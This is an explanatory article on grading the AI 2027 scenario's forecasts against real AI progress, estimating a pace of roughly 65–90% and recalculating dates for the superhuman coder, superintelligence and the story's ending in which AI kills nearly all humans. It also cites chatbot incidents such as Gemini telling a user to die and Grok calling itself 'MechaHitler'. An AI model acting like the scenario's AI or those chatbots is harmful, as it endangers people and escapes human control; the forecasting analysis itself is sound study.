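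If a measure starts too low but then grows as fast as it does in the story, it stays behind by a fixed amount of time. A score of 17% after ten months means the measure is about eight months behind. If it keeps pace with the story from then on, the gap stays the same, but the score rises to 50% by month 17 and 67% by month 25. This rise would look like an acceleration, even though the measure had grown no faster than in the story.

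The two readings also lead to different forecasts. A fixed delay of eight months would move an event from March 2027 to November 2027, while a pace of 17%, taken literally, would move it to 2036. Nobody proposes that date, but the example shows why a low score in one category should not count fully as evidence of slow progress. The AI Futures Project accepts that this makes "pace" a less natural term for the measure, but it still counts the shortfall as a real delay.

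The data are also poor. A reader commenting on the February grading pointed out that the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gave individual estimates of the speedup ranging from 30% to 700%. The authors replied that they "really wish we had better estimates of uplift".

### What the story got right and wrong

The authors also graded the story's descriptions and found that most of those for 2025 were on pace.

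In mid-2025 of the story, companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order food, but few people use them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip, and it struggled to find users. Specialised coding agents were growing quickly, as they do in the story. By September 2025 Claude Code was earning more than $500 million a year, and its use had grown more than tenfold in three months. The authors think coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than they expected. They also noted that people used agents through workplace chat programs less than the story suggests.

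Some of these successes deserve less credit than others. The story's account of how companies train an AI to follow a written specification was already true when the authors published it, and they call it an easy prediction. Some predictions are too vague to be clearly wrong. One reader complained that the authors predicted companies would "frequently" update their models without saying how often that was.

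The authors may also have been wrong about AI behaviour. They had predicted no more unprompted incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. xAI's chatbot Grok then called itself "MechaHitler", but the authors were unsure whether this counted against their prediction, because users had prompted some of the behaviour.

AI 2027 put the leading American company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but its authors estimated that the real leader was at most two months ahead. One reader doubted that any company led overall, since each was ahead in different areas. The error may have little effect on when a superhuman coder arrives, but in Veld's scenario a close race changes the ending.

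In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for the first half of that year. It found the early 2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very close to what had happened. The mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. It has the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects and prioritizing getting more computing power. The authors say they are not experts on China but would probably have heard about a change on that scale if it had happened.

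They predicted China's technical position more accurately. In the story, the best Chinese AIs are about six months behind OpenBrain's, and the Epoch Capabilities Index showed a gap of about seven months. Another copy of the post gives the gap as four months and suggests that the index may understate it. The story's figure of 12% for China's share of computing power still seemed reasonable to them, although they had little information about it.

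Company security was worse than predicted. In AI 2027, OpenBrain meets a security standard called SL3 by mid-2026, meaning it can protect itself against professional criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The authors thought Anthropic and OpenAI had not met that standard, because neither was secure against its own AI agents. The companies might do better on the narrower task of protecting their models from theft.

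The biggest numerical error was about public concern. The authors had picked a survey to track how important people thought AI was, and its results had not changed. They say AI does seem much more prominent than a year earlier, and wonder whether they picked the wrong survey. They may have, but people who work on AI risk mostly hear from others who already care about it, so the survey is better evidence than the authors' impression.

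Public concern should not affect an estimate of when an automated coder will arrive, because AI doesn't improve more slowly when voters aren't thinking about it. One of the authors later accepted that perhaps they should have left this measure out, which would have raised the pace. Public concern is more relevant to the later part of the story, where the public could put pressure on officials.

### From 65% to 70–90%

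An early outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable. It found that nearly everything in the scenario up to August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and described reality as only about a month behind. But those events covered just five months of the scenario. If five months of events take six months, they are happening at 83% of the scenario's pace, and the delay grows over time.

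In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. At 75%, the figure Kokotajlo used, events by mid-August 2026 had reached about April 2026 in the scenario.

This doesn't show that progress had picked up since February, because the group had also changed what it graded. It removed old predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025 and for computing power in late 2025. It also skipped the prediction about DeepCent's computing power for lack of data, and began to estimate the speedup from released AIs separately from the speedup from unreleased ones.

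Dropping the benchmark predictions probably raised the score, since SWE-bench Verified had been one of the worst results. For example, if five equally weighted categories averaged 65% and one of them scored 20%, removing that one would raise the average by 11 points, to 76%, without any change in AI. Dropping the computing-power predictions may have lowered the score, because most of those were on pace.

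There is a good case for removing old predictions, because a score for mid-2025 never changes and so becomes less informative about the current pace each month. But the two gradings can be compared fairly only if they use the same list.

In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that reality was five months ahead of the story in how much AI speeds up progress. By that measure, reality had covered roughly 24 months of the story in 19, a pace of about 125%. In February, a closely related measure had been far behind the story.

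That is a remarkable reversal, but the estimate is very uncertain. The bottom of METR's range gives the low figure of 1.24, which is roughly OpenBrain's overall speedup in early 2026. At that figure, reality would be moving at about half the story's pace on this measure instead of ahead of it. METR also says that much of the evidence it saw but could not publish had several plausible interpretations. The November estimate is therefore a reason to doubt that 75% is still right, but it doesn't justify replacing it with 125% for everything.

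The authors had warned in February that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be very confident about whether takeoff would begin in 2027. They listed some of the story's values for that time: software research going 1.9 times as fast because of AI, a leading company with $55 billion in annual revenue and a value of $2.5 trillion, and an 80% time horizon of about three working weeks. (A version of the December 2025 model adjusted to the story's speed needs a horizon of about a year by then, so a real horizon of two months would be ahead by one model and behind by the other.)

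### What the pace implies for the automated coder

According to the AI Futures Project, a pace of 75% puts the automated coder (AC) in mid-2027. Kokotajlo adds that 60% would put it in early 2028. The calculation takes the time from publication to the milestone in the story, divides it by the pace, and adds the result to the publication date. With April 2025 written as 2025.25 and January 2027 as 2027, the 75% case is

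2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 = 2027.58,

or about August 2027. At 60% the result is 2028.17, or about the start of March 2028.

The story's best-known date is March 2027, when the superhuman coder (SC) arrives. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the SC would arrive in October 2027. The authors' calculation gives August because it starts from the automated coder (AC), an easier milestone, which their formula places in January 2027, when Agent-2 is OpenBrain's best AI.

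January is a reasonable choice, but it is a judgement, because the group defined the AC after it wrote the story and it is unclear from Agent-2's skills whether it would qualify. Moving the starting date by one month moves the result by 1.3 months at a pace of 75% and by 1.7 months at 60%.

### Stretching the whole calendar

The same arithmetic works for any date in the story. The results below are not the authors' forecasts, and the months depend on the assumption that everything moves at the same pace. The 90% column is the top of the range from August 2026.

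| Event in the race ending | Story | At 90% | At 75% | At 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | May 2027 | October 2027 | June 2028 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | March 2028 | October 2028 | September 2029 |
| AI kills nearly all humans | Mid-2030 | December 2030 | February 2032 | November 2033 |

A slower pace delays later events more. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the superhuman coder arrives about eight months late, superintelligence almost eleven months late, and the killing more than twenty. But the grading covered only the first year and a half of the story, before AI does most of the research and long before it builds any factories. There is little reason to expect the same pace in those later stages.

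At 65% of the scenario's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The AI Futures Project then adjusted these dates for slower growth in computing power and research staff. It set its model to reproduce them without the slowdown, then added the slowdown. This moved the takeoff to mid-2028 through mid-2030, delaying its start by roughly half a year and its end by about a year.

A slow 2025 is also weak evidence about the feedback loop that the takeoff's length depends on. Benchmarks could lag for two years and the feedback could still be strong once AI has good research taste. Progress could also stay on schedule until the superhuman coder arrives, then slow down because experiments need more chips.

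Applying the slower pace to factory construction makes even less sense. Slower progress on software benchmarks in 2025 is no reason to expect a superintelligence to need 40 months instead of 30 to build the factories it needs to manage without people.

Keeping some stages at their original length changes the last date a lot.

| What runs at the slower pace | Killing, at 75% | Killing, at 60% |
|---|---|---|
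| Everything | February 2032 | November 2033 |
| Only the period up to superintelligence | April 2031 | March 2032 |
| Only the period up to the superhuman coder | January 2031 | September 2031 |

At 75% of the scenario's pace, about half of the delay in the top row comes from stretching the factory stage, and the grading includes no evidence about that stage. Real construction could also take much longer than in the story, which would make all six dates too early.

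Slower AI progress would also change where the story's decisions fall in the election cycle. AI 2027 has the committee vote in October 2027 to keep using Agent-4. At 75% of the scenario's pace, that vote would come in August 2028, three months before an American presidential election. At 60%, it would come in June 2029, under a president who had taken office that January. A new president might appoint a different committee or accept the treaty with China that the President in the story turns down.
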